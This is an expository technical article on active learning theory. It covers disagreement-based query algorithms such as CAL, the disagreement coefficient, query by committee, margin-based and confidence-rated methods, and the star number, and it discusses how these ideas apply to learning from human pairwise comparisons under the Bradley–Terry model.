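# Active learning theory and learning from human comparisons: disagreement-based queries, their guarantees, and how far they carry over

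## Choosing which labels to ask for: the setting and the measures of success

Active learning is supervised machine learning in which the algorithm chooses the examples that a person labels. In ordinary supervised learning, which this field calls passive learning, the labelled examples are a random sample. Researchers are interested in choosing examples because labelling them takes more work than collecting them. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) gives the example of sorting web pages into news and everything else. A crawler collects millions of pages quickly, but somebody has to read each page to label it. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, took nearly 49,000 paid annotators more than two years, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023).

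Most of the theory concerns labels that are categories, such as "news" or "not news". When training language models, the label is often a person's choice between two responses, and such choices are also scarce. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, point out that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. Whether a guarantee for categories still holds for choices depends on exactly what is guaranteed, so the definitions need to be precise.

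### Hypotheses, error and label complexity

A classifier h gives every input x a label, 0 or 1. Inputs come from some fixed probability distribution, and the error rate err(h) is the probability that h gives a fresh input the wrong label. The learner picks its classifier from a set of candidate rules, the hypothesis class: all cut-off points on a line, say, or all straight lines that divide a plane in two. The lowest error rate that any rule in the class attains is the best-in-class error, ν. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the learner has to output a classifier ĥ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

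err(ĥ) ≤ ν + ε.

This is the "probably approximately correct", or PAC, standard.

Learning is realizable when some rule in the class is exactly right, so that ν = 0, and agnostic when no rule is assumed to be. Realizability commonly fails because the labels are noisy, so that the same input is sometimes labeled 1 and sometimes 0, or because the class does not contain the true rule. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly over [0,1], the true label is 1 between 0.3 and 0.9 and 0 elsewhere, and the class contains only rules that assign 1 from some point z upwards. The best such rule puts z at 0.3 and is wrong on everything above 0.9, so ν = 0.1, and no number of labels will bring the error below that.

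The usual measure of how rich a class is is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules have d = 1 because they can give a single point either label, but with two points they can't label the left one 1 and the right one 0. Intervals, which label 1 inside and 0 outside, have d = 2 because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. As Zhu explains, a passive learner can meet the PAC standard for a class exactly when d is finite, and the number of labels it needs then grows in proportion to d and as a power of 1/ε. For active learning, d is a much poorer guide to the number of labels needed.

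Label complexity is the number of labels needed to reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. When the learner asks for comparisons instead of labels, the term is query complexity. Authors count labels in different ways. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, require a single number that suffices for every true rule and every distribution of inputs. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, lets the number depend on both, and measures error on average instead of with high probability. His count includes only the labels needed to find a good classifier, which can be far fewer than those needed to find one and verify that it is good.

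### Three ways of choosing a query

In stream-based learning, inputs arrive one at a time and the learner decides immediately whether to ask for each label. In pool-based learning, the learner has a large pool of unlabelled inputs and may ask about any of them, in any order. In membership query synthesis, the learner creates its own inputs, which need not resemble anything in the data. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) treats synthesis as the extreme case of pool-based learning, where the pool contains every possible input.

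Each setting in that list gives the learner more freedom than the one before. *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (2014) notes that a pool is slightly better than a stream, since the learner can look at all the unlabelled data before its first request. Often a pool learner needs just as many labels as a stream learner but less unlabelled data. *Interactive algorithms* (2016) considers a pool learner that needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels and 1/ε unlabelled inputs. A stream learner can match it with the same number of labels and at most about log(1/ε)/ε inputs, the extra inputs being needed because it has to wait for the one it wants to turn up. At ε = 0.001, that is up to ten times as many inputs, ignoring constants.

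An old practical objection to composing inputs, which Wang and Dughmi repeat, is that people may not be able to make sense of them. The learner also still needs a sample from the distribution, because without one, nearly all of the distribution could lie where the learner never asked.

### Binary search for a threshold

The standard example of a saving in labels is learning a threshold. Inputs are spread evenly over [0,1], and the noiseless label is 0 below some unknown point z and 1 from z upwards. The goal is an error of at most ε = 0.001, which means placing the learner's cut-off within 0.001 of z.

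A learner that gets labels for random points needs on the order of 1/ε of them, or 1,000. Only the labelled points nearest to z on either side carry information, and with n random points each lies about 1/n away on average. A guarantee that holds with at least 95 per cent probability takes more labels. The chance that all n points miss the stretch of length ε just above z is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the same is true of the stretch just below. Keeping the sum of these two chances under 5 per cent requires about 3,700 labels.

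If the learner can choose which points to have labelled, it can use binary search. It starts by requesting the label at 0.5. If z is 0.3, that label is 1, so z must lie in the lower half. The learner then requests labels at 0.25 (0), 0.375 (1), 0.3125 (1) and 0.28125 (0). These five labels confine z to an interval of length 1/32. After ten labels the interval is 1/1,024 long, which is less than 0.001, so any cut-off inside it is accurate enough. Reaching an error of one in a million would take 20 labels with binary search, compared with on the order of a million for randomly drawn points.

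The learner makes up the points in those queries, but it can do nearly as well by choosing from a pool. In Hanneke's procedure, the learner sorts the m points of the pool, asks for the label of the middle one, discards the half whose labels are now settled, and repeats. After at most log₂(m) + 1 requests, it knows where the labels switch from 0 to 1 and can fill in the rest. It then gives any passive algorithm the same labelled data that requesting every label would have produced. A pool of 4,096 points is enough for the 95 per cent guarantee above, and it requires at most 13 labels.

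Four features of the example make this possible. Every rule in the class respects the order of the inputs, so one answer settles the labels of many unqueried points. Either answer to the middle query removes half of what remains. Inputs close to the boundary are available to query. Finally, the answers are always right. If the first answer had been wrong, the search with z = 0.3 would have moved into the upper half and closed in on 0.5, for an error of 0.2, and no later answer would have contradicted the first.

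Intervals show how fragile the saving in labels is. A label of 0 gives almost no information about other points, because the interval could still be to the left or to the right, so the learner must find a 1 before it can use binary search. If the interval has width 0.1, finding a 1 takes ten random labels on average, and two binary searches then locate the ends with about twenty more. If the width is 0.002, the first stage alone takes 500 labels on average. For a given ε, active learning is no better than passive in the worst case over all intervals, though d has risen only from 1 to 2. Yet Hanneke shows that if the interval is fixed and has positive width, the active learner eventually needs far fewer labels than the passive one as ε shrinks. Even then, checking an answer can be hard: a learner that has seen only 0s and answers "always 0" may be right, but it would need many more labels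 to find out.

### A comparison as a label

A person who chooses between two options also gives a yes-or-no label. The input is now a pair (a, b), sometimes with a context x, such as a question with a and b as possible replies. The label is 1 if the person prefers a. A hypothesis is a rule that predicts these labels. Most commonly, the rule uses a reward function r, which gives each option a number, and predicts that the person will prefer the option with the higher reward.

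People don't answer like that every time. The Bradley–Terry model, named after a paper of 1952, makes the chance of each answer depend on how far apart the rewards are:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If a's reward exceeds b's by 1, the probability that a is preferred is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. A difference of 3 gives 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward, however many are collected. The model also makes the labels noisy, so at a difference of 1 even a perfect predictor is wrong 27 per cent of the time. Real human answers contain further kinds of noise.

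The curve flattens at the ends, which makes large differences hard to measure. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) measures this effect with a constant κ, one over the smallest slope of the curve. When rewards run from −5 to 5, κ already exceeds 22,000. At a difference of 9, the person picks the worse option about once in 8,100 comparisons, and at a difference of 10, about once in 22,000. Telling 9 from 10 therefore takes tens of thousands of comparisons, while a handful are enough to see which option is better.

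### Predicting answers, estimating rewards, choosing well

A learner can use comparisons for any of three purposes. It can predict the answers to further comparisons, which is classification with pairs as inputs. It can estimate the rewards, or at least their differences. Or it can choose an action with a high reward. Accurate estimates of all the reward differences help with both prediction and choice, but predicting comparisons well does not in general guarantee choosing well, or the reverse.

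In this example, items A, B and C have rewards 3, 1 and 0. The last column below gives a number of comparisons that is enough for the majority answer to be right with probability at least 95 per cent. This number is calculated from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to be from its expected value.

| Pair | Difference in reward | Probability that the better item wins | Comparisons that suffice |
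|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.88 | 11 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.95 | 8 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.73 | 29 |

A learner that happens to start with A can stop after 19 comparisons, having identified A as the best with probability at least 90 per cent. This meets the third aim, but the learner has learned nothing about how B compares with C. If it guesses that C is better, its rule is wrong on one of the three pairs, and its error rate over all three is about 15 percentage points above the best possible. If B's reward were 0.1 instead of 1, finding out whether B or C is better would take about 2,400 comparisons and would not improve the choice of A.

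The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose there are 1,000 items, one with reward 10 and the rest close to 0, and a rule that orders the others perfectly but puts the best item last. The rule misorders 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2 per cent. That is an excellent error rate for classification, but a learner that acts on the rule gives up almost all the available reward.

### Bandits, duels, regret and the gap

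In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees a noisy reward for that action only. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees some information about the round, such as who is visiting a website, and the best action may depend on that information. Zhu distinguishes the goal of losing as little reward as possible along the way from the goal of identifying the best action at the end. Under the second goal, poor actions during the search do no harm beyond the time they take.

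In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context, picks two actions and may learn which one is preferred. Sekhari and colleagues study a version in which the learner plays a pair in every round but decides whether to query the expert, and gets no feedback if it doesn't. The contexts may arrive in any order, even the worst one for the learner, whereas the classification theory assumes random draws from a fixed distribution. Preferences need not come from rewards, but they must be transitive: if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. Without some such condition, preferences might form a cycle with no best action. The Bradley–Terry model is always transitive.

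Regret is the total reward lost by not having played the best action in every round. When the learner plays two actions per round, regret can be counted in different ways. Sekhari and colleagues add up the shortfalls of both actions, while Ben Yahmed and colleagues average them, which gives half the total. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also describe weak regret, which counts only the shortfall of the better action in the pair. In the example above, playing A against B gives an average regret of 1 and a weak regret of 0. To bring the average regret to zero, the learner has to play A against A, but it learns nothing from that comparison. A common benchmark is regret that grows like √T over T rounds, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero. At 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, or 0.01 per round.

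The gap, Δ, is the margin by which the best action beats the second best. Among A, B and C it is 2, and the difference between B and C doesn't affect it. With contexts, Sekhari and colleagues take the smallest such margin over all of them, so a single context with a near-tie makes Δ small for the whole problem. Near a tie, the number of comparisons needed to find the better of two actions grows as 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples it. But the reward lost by choosing the worse action also shrinks, so a learner that cares only about regret over a limited number of rounds may do better to leave a near-tie unresolved.

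## Asking only where the remaining hypotheses disagree

Binary search works on a line because the inputs have an order, and most hypothesis classes have nothing like it. But a learner can apply the same idea without an order, by keeping track of the rules that could still be right and asking for a label only when those rules disagree about an input. *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* (1989), a paper on neural networks, proposed asking only about inputs from a "region of uncertainty", where the learner could still be wrong. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) introduced the first general-purpose algorithm of this kind in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. Researchers now call it CAL, after the three authors.

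The algorithm rests on two sets, one of hypotheses and one of inputs. The version space V is the set of hypotheses that agree with every label seen so far. It starts as the whole class and can only shrink. The disagreement region DIS(V) is the set of inputs on which at least two hypotheses in V give different labels:

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ g(x) for some h and g in V}.

Suppose the class is all cut-offs on [0,1], and the learner has seen a 0 at 0.17 and a 1 at 0.62. Then V holds the cut-offs above 0.17 and up to 0.62, and DIS(V) holds the inputs between those two points. The two sets look alike here because each cut-off is itself a point on the line. If the hypotheses are instead straight lines dividing a plane, V is a set of lines, and DIS(V) is the set of points that at least two of those lines classify differently. P(DIS(V)) is the probability that a new input is disputed, meaning that it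 falls in DIS(V).

### CAL, line by line

CAL is a stream-based algorithm for the realizable case, and the learner has a budget of n labels.

1. Let V be the whole hypothesis class.
2. Take the next input x.
3. If x is in DIS(V), ask for its label and remove from V every hypothesis that gives x the other label.
4. If x is not in DIS(V), don't ask, and leave V as it is.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then output any hypothesis in V.

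Here is a run for cut-offs, with the true one at 0.3:

| Input | Disputed? | Label | Cut-offs left in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | yes | 1 | 0 to 0.62 |
| 0.81 | no | not asked (must be 1) | 0 to 0.62 |
| 0.17 | yes | 0 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
| 0.45 | yes | 1 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| 0.09 | no | not asked (must be 0) | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| 0.53 | no | not asked (must be 1) | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0 | 0.25 to 0.45 |

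The learner has labels for all seven inputs but asked for only four. The other three labels must be correct, and the argument doesn't depend on lines or cut-offs. Let h* be the hypothesis that is right on every input. A label removes only hypotheses that get it wrong, so h* always stays in V. If x is outside the disagreement region, all the hypotheses in V, including h*, give it the same label. That label is therefore correct, and asking for it would not have removed any hypotheses. So at every step V is the same set the learner would have if it had been given the labels of all the inputs so far.

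The guarantees of passive learning therefore carry over unchanged. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) cites the standard guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits on the order of (1/ε)(d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) random labelled inputs has error at most ε. CAL must examine as many inputs as the passive learner. It reduces only the number of labels, by an amount that depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks.

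For cut-offs with evenly spread inputs, the region of disagreement shrinks fast. After t inputs, V fills the gap between the two inputs nearest to the true cut-off, which is about 2/t wide on average, so the next input needs a label with probability about 2/t. Over the 3,700 inputs that give the 95 per cent guarantee at ε = 0.001, these probabilities add up to about 16 labels on average when the true cut-off is 0.3. Binary search on a pool of similar size needed at most 13. At ε = 0.00001, CAL has to see about 370,000 inputs but requests only about 25 labels.

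In lecture slides on the algorithm, Mohri lists two drawbacks, the computation needed to maintain V and the need for data that some hypothesis fits perfectly. The first is less serious than it looks, because the learner never has to write V out. To check whether an input x is disputed, the learner can try to find a hypothesis in the class that fits all the past labels, once with x labelled 1 and once with x labelled 0. The input is disputed exactly when both attempts succeed. For linear separators each attempt is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly, but for many richer classes finding a perfect fit is hard. The need for perfect data is more serious, because a single wrong label permanently removes h* from V.

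### The disagreement coefficient

Labels eliminate hypotheses with large errors, so after a while every hypothesis left in V is close to h*. The disagreement region can still be large, because if each hypothesis differs from h* in a different place, together they can disagree on almost every input. The disagreement coefficient θ, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how large the region can be relative to the hypotheses' distance from h*.

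Let the distance between two hypotheses be the probability that they give a fresh input different labels. In the realizable case the distance between h and h* is just the error rate of h. Write B(h*, r) for the set of hypotheses within distance r of h*. Then

θ(r₀) = the largest value of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r over all r > r₀,

or 1 if that value is smaller than 1. The numerator is the share of inputs that the hypotheses in the ball dispute between them, and the denominator is the most that any one of them can differ from h*. For cut-offs under the uniform distribution, the hypotheses within distance r of the true cut-off z are the cut-offs from z − r to z + r. They dispute the stretch between those two points, which has probability 2r, so θ = 2.

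Since no probability exceeds 1, θ(r₀) is at most 1/r₀. Some definitions of θ use the largest ratio over all r between 0 and 1, while Mohri's slides use the limit as r goes to 0. Radii below ε don't matter for a learner that stops at error ε, so θ(ε) is the relevant number.

### Counting the labels

A rough count shows where the bound θ·d·log(1/ε) comes from. Suppose every hypothesis in V is within distance r of h*, and the learner wants to halve that radius. By the passive guarantee, it needs about 2d/r more inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each is disputed with probability at most θr, so the learner requests at most about 2θd labels. This number doesn't depend on r, because halving a smaller radius takes more inputs but the learner asks about a proportionally smaller share of them. Getting from radius 1 to radius ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is on the order of θ·d·log(1/ε)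 labels.

*Active Learning* (Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz, 2010), a set of lecture notes, gives a full proof for a class with a finite number N of hypotheses. Its version of the algorithm collects a batch of k disputed inputs, requests all k labels, removes the hypotheses that got any of them wrong, and repeats until P(DIS(V)) is at most ε. Stopping there is safe because h* is in V, so any other hypothesis in V can differ from h* only inside the disagreement region, which has probability at most ε.

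The proof shows that, with high probability, a batch reduces P(DIS(V)) by at least half.

1. Call a hypothesis in V bad if its error rate is above p/(2θ). All its errors are inside the disagreement region, which has probability p, so on a random disputed input it errs with probability above 1/(2θ).
2. A bad hypothesis survives k such labels with probability at most (1 − 1/(2θ))ᵏ, which is at most exp(−k/(2θ)).
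3. There are at most N bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives is at most N·exp(−k/(2θ)). Let n be log₂(1/ε), rounded up. Taking k = 2θ·ln(nN/δ) makes this probability δ/n.
4. If no bad hypothesis survives, everything left in V is within distance p/(2θ) of h*. By the definition of θ, the new disagreement region has probability at most θ · p/(2θ) = p/2.

After n batches the disagreement region has shrunk from at most 1 to at most ε. Each batch fails with probability at most δ/n, so the whole run fails with probability at most δ. The number of labels is n times k, or

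2θ · log₂(1/ε) · ln(nN/δ), up to rounding.

For a class of a million evenly spaced cut-offs, with θ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the proof uses n = 10 and k = 77 when ε = 0.001, which makes 770 labels. When ε = 0.00001, it uses n = 17 and k = 79, or 1,343 labels. Random labelling takes about 3,700 labels in the first case and 370,000 in the second. The guaranteed label counts are much higher than the 16 and 25 labels that CAL uses on average, but they grow in the same way when ε shrinks. Choosing k in the batch version also requires knowing θ, which CAL does not need.

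Most classes of interest are infinite. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz handle them by drawing m unlabelled inputs first and working only with those. By a result known as Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most about mᵈ different ways. This number takes the place of N, and its logarithm is d·ln(m), which is how d enters the bound. A sharper analysis by Hanneke, which Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, use as their point of comparison, puts the number of labels at the order of

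θ(ε) · log(1/ε) · (d·log θ(ε) + log log(1/ε)).

Wiener and colleagues show that bounds based on θ are still sometimes too high by a factor of d. They offer a more exact measure, the size of the smallest part of a labelled sample that leaves the same version space as the whole sample. For cut-offs, two labels are enough however large the sample, one on either side of the true cut-off. CAL must query at least this many labels, because the labels it queries determine V by themselves. With high probability, it queries at most this number times some logarithmic factors.

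However, θ is the right quantity for judging whether CAL saves many labels or few. Wiener and colleagues prove that, whenever passive learning needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels, the number CAL needs grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε) if and only if θ(r) grows no faster than a power of log(1/r). The best case is a bounded θ. When θ(r) is close to 1/r, the bound guarantees no improvement over passive learning.

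### Intervals and linear separators

Intervals on [0,1] are only slightly more complex than cut-offs, but their θ can be very high. Suppose the true interval has width w and inputs are evenly spread. If r is smaller than w, any hypothesis within distance r of the true interval must overlap it, so each of its ends is within r of the corresponding true end. The disputed inputs then fill four stretches of length r, one on each side of each true end, and the ratio is 4. If r is larger than w, the hypotheses within distance r also include tiny intervals anywhere in [0,1], since a tiny interval that misses the true one is at a distance of barely more than w. Every input is therefore disputed, and the ratio is 1/r, which is less than 1/w. *Active Learning with Connections to Confidence-rated Prediction* states the resulting bound, that θ is at most the larger of 4 and 1/w.

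So θ is at most 10 for an interval of width 0.1 and at most 500 for one of width 0.002. Finding a first 1 also takes 10 and 500 random labels on average. Until CAL finds a 1, its version space contains tiny intervals that include any new input and others that don't, so it requests every label, as a passive learner would. If the true rule labels every input 0, CAL never finds a 1, and θ(ε) = 1/ε.

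Linear separators through the origin are the standard test case. An input is now a point x with d coordinates, a hypothesis is a direction w, and the label depends on the sign of w·x, which gives the side of the plane perpendicular to w that x lies on. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. Two separators at an angle α then disagree on a fraction α/π of the inputs, so the ball B(h*, r) contains every separator within an angle πr of the true one, w*.

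A point is disputed if tilting the separator by up to πr can put the point on the other side, which happens when |w*·x| is at most about πr. On a sphere in many dimensions, most points are close to any given plane through the centre, and the size of w*·x is typically 1/√d. When r is small, a band of half-width πr around the plane therefore has probability of about r·√(2πd), or 2.5·r·√d, so θ is of order √d. Hanneke's exact statement, as Wiener and colleagues report it, is that θ(r₀) is within a factor of 4 of the smaller of π√d and 1/r₀.

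With d = 100 features, all separators with an error rate of at most 0.01 are within 1.8 degrees of the true one, but at least two of them disagree on any given input about 25 per cent of the time. With d = 10,000, this rises to 99.8 per cent.

Putting θ ≈ √d into the label bound gives on the order of d^1.5·log(1/ε) labels for CAL on the sphere, far fewer than the d/ε of passive learning when ε is small. Wiener and colleagues cite two results from Hanneke's work on general linear separators that don't require a uniform distribution. If the inputs have a density, θ(r) grows more slowly than 1/r as r shrinks, so CAL eventually beats passive learning. If the density is also bounded, is zero outside a bounded region, and is continuous at some point where the true separator crosses that region, θ stays below a constant as r shrinks. The constant depends on the distribution and the true separator,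 and it can be large.

### Choosing among the disputed inputs

Hanneke mentions that people call disagreement-based methods "mellow", since the least one can expect of an active learner is that it not ask for labels it can already infer. CAL treats a disputed input the same whether the remaining hypotheses split evenly on it or only one disagrees with all the others.

At the end of the run in the table above, the cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.45 remain. If the next input is 0.26, CAL queries its label. Only a twentieth of the remaining cut-offs label it 1, so the answer is probably 0, which would remove only that twentieth. Querying 0.35 would remove half of V whatever the answer. This waste is mild on a line. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz point out that a random disputed input has an even chance of landing in the middle half of the remaining interval, in which case its label removes at least a quarter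 of the interval. On the sphere, the waste increases the bound by a factor of √d, and researchers have found several ways to avoid it.

Generalized binary search always asks about the input that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly between labels 0 and 1. In Zhang's description, the learner first draws a pool of unlabelled inputs, large enough that any hypothesis that labels the whole pool correctly has error at most ε. Hypotheses that label the pool identically count as one. The learner then queries inputs from the pool, discarding the hypotheses that gave the wrong label each time, until one labelling is left. A pool of m inputs allows at most (em/d)ᵈ labellings, where e ≈ 2.718, so d·log₂(em/d) queries would be enough if each one halved the number left. With 100 features and a pool of 100,000 inputs, that is about 1,140 queries.

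But an input that splits the hypotheses evenly doesn't always exist. Suppose the hypotheses are intervals, and the learner has seen 0s at evenly spaced points that cut the line into 50 gaps. Each remaining interval lies inside one gap, so even the best query, in the middle of a gap, removes only about one per cent of them if the answer is another 0. According to Zhang, nobody has a clear analysis of this greedy rule for classes in general. The closest thing to one is Dasgupta's splitting index, from 2005, which rates an input by how many pairs of far-apart hypotheses are certain to lose at least one member, whatever the label. Hanneke regards this as the first general analysis of label complexity in the realizable case. It shows that on the sphere, on the order of d·log(1/ε) labels are enough, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can do.

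Query by committee, which Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby analysed in 1997, reaches a similar result by drawing hypotheses at random. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the hypotheses, and the true hypothesis is assumed to be drawn from it. For each new input, the learner draws two hypotheses at random from the version space, weighted by the prior, and requests the label if they disagree. If a share q of the version space gives the input a 1, this happens with probability 2q(1 − q). In the example, the probability is 50 per cent for the input 0.35 and 9.5 per cent for 0.26, whereas CAL would request the label in both cases. Hanneke calls query by committee a Bayesian variant of CAL that takes the amount of disagreement into account.

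Freund and colleagues proved that if each answer gives, on average, at least some fixed amount of information about which hypothesis is true, the number of labels needed is exponentially smaller than the known bounds for passive learning. Cut-offs meet this condition, and so do linear separators that split a uniform distribution nearly in half. The method requires noiseless labels, a prior that is not badly wrong, and a way to draw random hypotheses from V. Drawing these hypotheses is computationally demanding for most classes.

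Margin-based selection is less general because it relies on the geometry of linear separators. The learner keeps a single current separator w and works in rounds. In each round, it requests labels only for inputs in a narrow band around the current plane, where |w·x| is at most some width b. It then picks the separator near w that makes the fewest mistakes on the new labels and narrows the band for the next round.

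The band can be much smaller than the disagreement region because each separator makes most of its errors very close to the plane, and all the savings on the sphere depend on this. With 100 features, the separators within 1.8 degrees of w* together dispute 25 per cent of the inputs, but a single separator at the full 1.8 degrees differs from w* on only one per cent. A calculation that treats the coordinates as normally distributed shows that a band containing five per cent of the inputs captures about 98 per cent of that separator's errors, whichever way it tilts. Only a few separators are wrong on any given input in the rest of the disputed region. A learner that ignores these inputs leaves each hypothesis with an unchecked error of at most about 0.0002. With 10,000 features, the disagreement region grows to 99.8 per cent of the inputs, while the band still contains only five per cent.

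The learner doesn't have to be very accurate inside the band. If the band holds five per cent of the inputs and the round's target is an overall error of half a per cent, a ten per cent error rate within the band is enough, ignoring the small error outside it. Reaching that rate takes a number of labels proportional to d, and this number is the same in every round because the band and the target shrink together. Over log(1/ε) rounds, the total is on the order of d·log(1/ε). Zhang's statement of the theorem has a second factor of log(1/ε), which depends on how one sets the band widths.

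In exchange, the proofs assume that the inputs are distributed uniformly on the sphere or follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, as it is for a normal distribution or a uniform distribution over a convex shape. It is isotropic if it has mean zero and the same spread in all directions. If the inputs are far from meeting these conditions, a narrow band may miss a large part of some hypothesis's errors, and the algorithm would not detect this.

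### The confidence-rated method

Zhang and Chaudhuri looked for a rule that ignores the unimportant disagreements, as the band does, but works for any class and any distribution. They start from a predictor that may abstain. Given the version space V and a set of m unlabelled inputs, the predictor chooses three probabilities for each input i: that it answers 1 (ξᵢ), that it answers 0 (ζᵢ), and that it abstains (γᵢ). It may abstain as often as it has to, but where it answers, it has to stay close to every hypothesis in V, because any of them could be the true one. The best such predictor is the solution of a linear programme:

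minimize γ₁ + … + γₘ,

subject to ξᵢ + ζᵢ + γᵢ = 1 for every input, and, for every h in V,

(sum of ζᵢ where h gives a 1) + (sum of ξᵢ where h gives a 0) ≤ η·m.

The left-hand side of the last condition is the expected number of inputs on which the predictor's answer differs from h's. The tolerance η is the largest share of such inputs the learner will accept. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that in the realizable case no other predictor with the same tolerance abstains less.

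When η is 0, the predictor can answer only where all the hypotheses in V agree, so it abstains on exactly the inputs where they disagree. Asking for a label whenever it abstains is then the same as running CAL. With a positive η, the predictor can also give answers that differ from those of a few hypotheses, as long as it doesn't differ from any single hypothesis too often. On the sphere with 100 features and error rates up to 0.01, it can follow w* outside a narrow band and abstain inside it. With η set to 1/64 of the radius, a band containing just over five per cent of the inputs is enough. The linear programme finds a solution at least this good without using any information about the band or the sphere.

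The active learner runs in rounds and halves its target error each time. In a round with target ε_k, it

1. draws a fresh set of unlabelled inputs;
2. solves the linear programme with η = ε_k/64, and notes the average probability of abstaining, φ;
3. draws inputs in proportion to their probability of abstention and asks for their labels, on the order of (φ/ε_k)·d of them, up to logarithmic factors;
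4. removes the hypotheses that got any of these labels wrong.

The number in step 3 follows the same logic as the band. The learner needs an error of about ε_k overall, so an error of about ε_k/φ is enough on the inputs where the predictor abstains. The label bound looks like Hanneke's, except that the largest value of φ/ε_k over the rounds replaces θ. This value never exceeds θ(ε), because a tolerance above zero can only reduce the number of abstentions.

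For linear separators with isotropic log-concave inputs, θ(r) can be of order √d·log(1/r), while φ/ε_k stays below a constant. The label bound in the realizable case is then

log(1/ε) · (d + log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

times a constant. This matches the best bound for margin-based selection. Compared with the bound for disagreement-based methods under the same distributions, Zhang and Chaudhuri save a factor of about √d·log(1/ε).

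The table below compares the methods for linear separators on the sphere. The numbers in the third column are for 100 features and an error of 0.001. They omit constants and smaller factors, so only the ratios between them are meaningful.

| Method | Order of labels | d = 100, ε = 0.001 | What it assumes or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | d/ε | 100,000 | random labelled inputs |
| CAL | d^1.5·log(1/ε) | 6,900 | noiseless labels |
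| Splitting, a form of generalized binary search | d·log(1/ε) | 690 | noiseless labels |
| Query by committee | d·log(1/ε) | 690 | noiseless labels, a prior, random draws from V |
| Margin-based selection | d·log(1/ε) | 690 | linear separators and a suitable input distribution |
| Confidence-rated method | d·log(1/ε) | 690 | very many unlabelled inputs and a large linear programme |

CAL may do better in practice than its guarantee in the table, because bounds based on θ can be loose. But Hanneke notes that CAL is known to be suboptimal on some problems, so its weaker guarantee isn't only due to proof technique. The sharper rules also differ in how they handle wrong labels. CAL and Zhang and Chaudhuri's method have extensions that work when no hypothesis is exactly right, whatever the source of the errors, while generalized binary search has such extensions only for limited kinds of noise.

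The confidence-rated method is the most general of the sharper rules, but it needs more computation and unlabelled data. Its linear programme can have up to (em/d)ᵈ constraints, one for each way the hypotheses in V label the inputs. The number of unlabelled inputs it needs grows as 1/ε², compared with roughly 1/ε for CAL, and the constants in the proof are enormous. With only ten features and a target error of 0.1, the formula for a single round gives about 100 billion unlabelled inputs. A practical version would use far fewer, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

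The method doesn't save labels on every problem, either. It does well on the sphere because the separators make most of their errors in the same place, near the plane. A problem where it does badly has 1,000 inputs, a true rule that labels them all 0, and 100 rival hypotheses, each of which labels a different ten inputs 1. Each rival has an error rate of 0.01, and together they disagree with the true rule on all 1,000 inputs. With η at 1/64 of that error rate, the predictor still has to abstain about 98 per cent of the time. The rivals' errors don't overlap, so a label that rules out one rival doesn't help rule out the other 99.

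## When large savings are possible at all: the star number and the kind of query

No method that asks only for labels does much better on that last problem. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, show that when labels are noiseless, this arrangement of rival hypotheses is the only obstacle to large savings. They use the star number, s, to measure how large such an arrangement a hypothesis class allows.

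### The star number

The star number s of a class is the largest number of points x₁, …, x_s for which the class contains a hypothesis h₀ and, for each xᵢ, another hypothesis hᵢ that differs from h₀ at xᵢ but at none of the other chosen points. If such sets of points exist in every size, s is infinite.

For cut-offs, the star number s is 2. Let h₀ have its cut-off at 0.3, and choose the points 0.2 and 0.4. Moving the cut-off to 0.1 changes only the label of 0.2, and moving it to 0.5 changes only the label of 0.4. A third point at 0.6 can't be added, because any cut-off that changes the label of 0.6 also changes the label of 0.4.

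For intervals, the star number s is infinite. However many points there are, h₀ can be an interval that misses them all, and a tiny interval around any one point then differs from h₀ on that point alone. Requiring a minimum width w on [0,1] makes s finite. The points can then be little more than w/2 apart, since the interval around each point has to avoid only the neighbouring points. Hanneke and Yang show that s is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2, so for w = 0.1 it is between 20 and 22.

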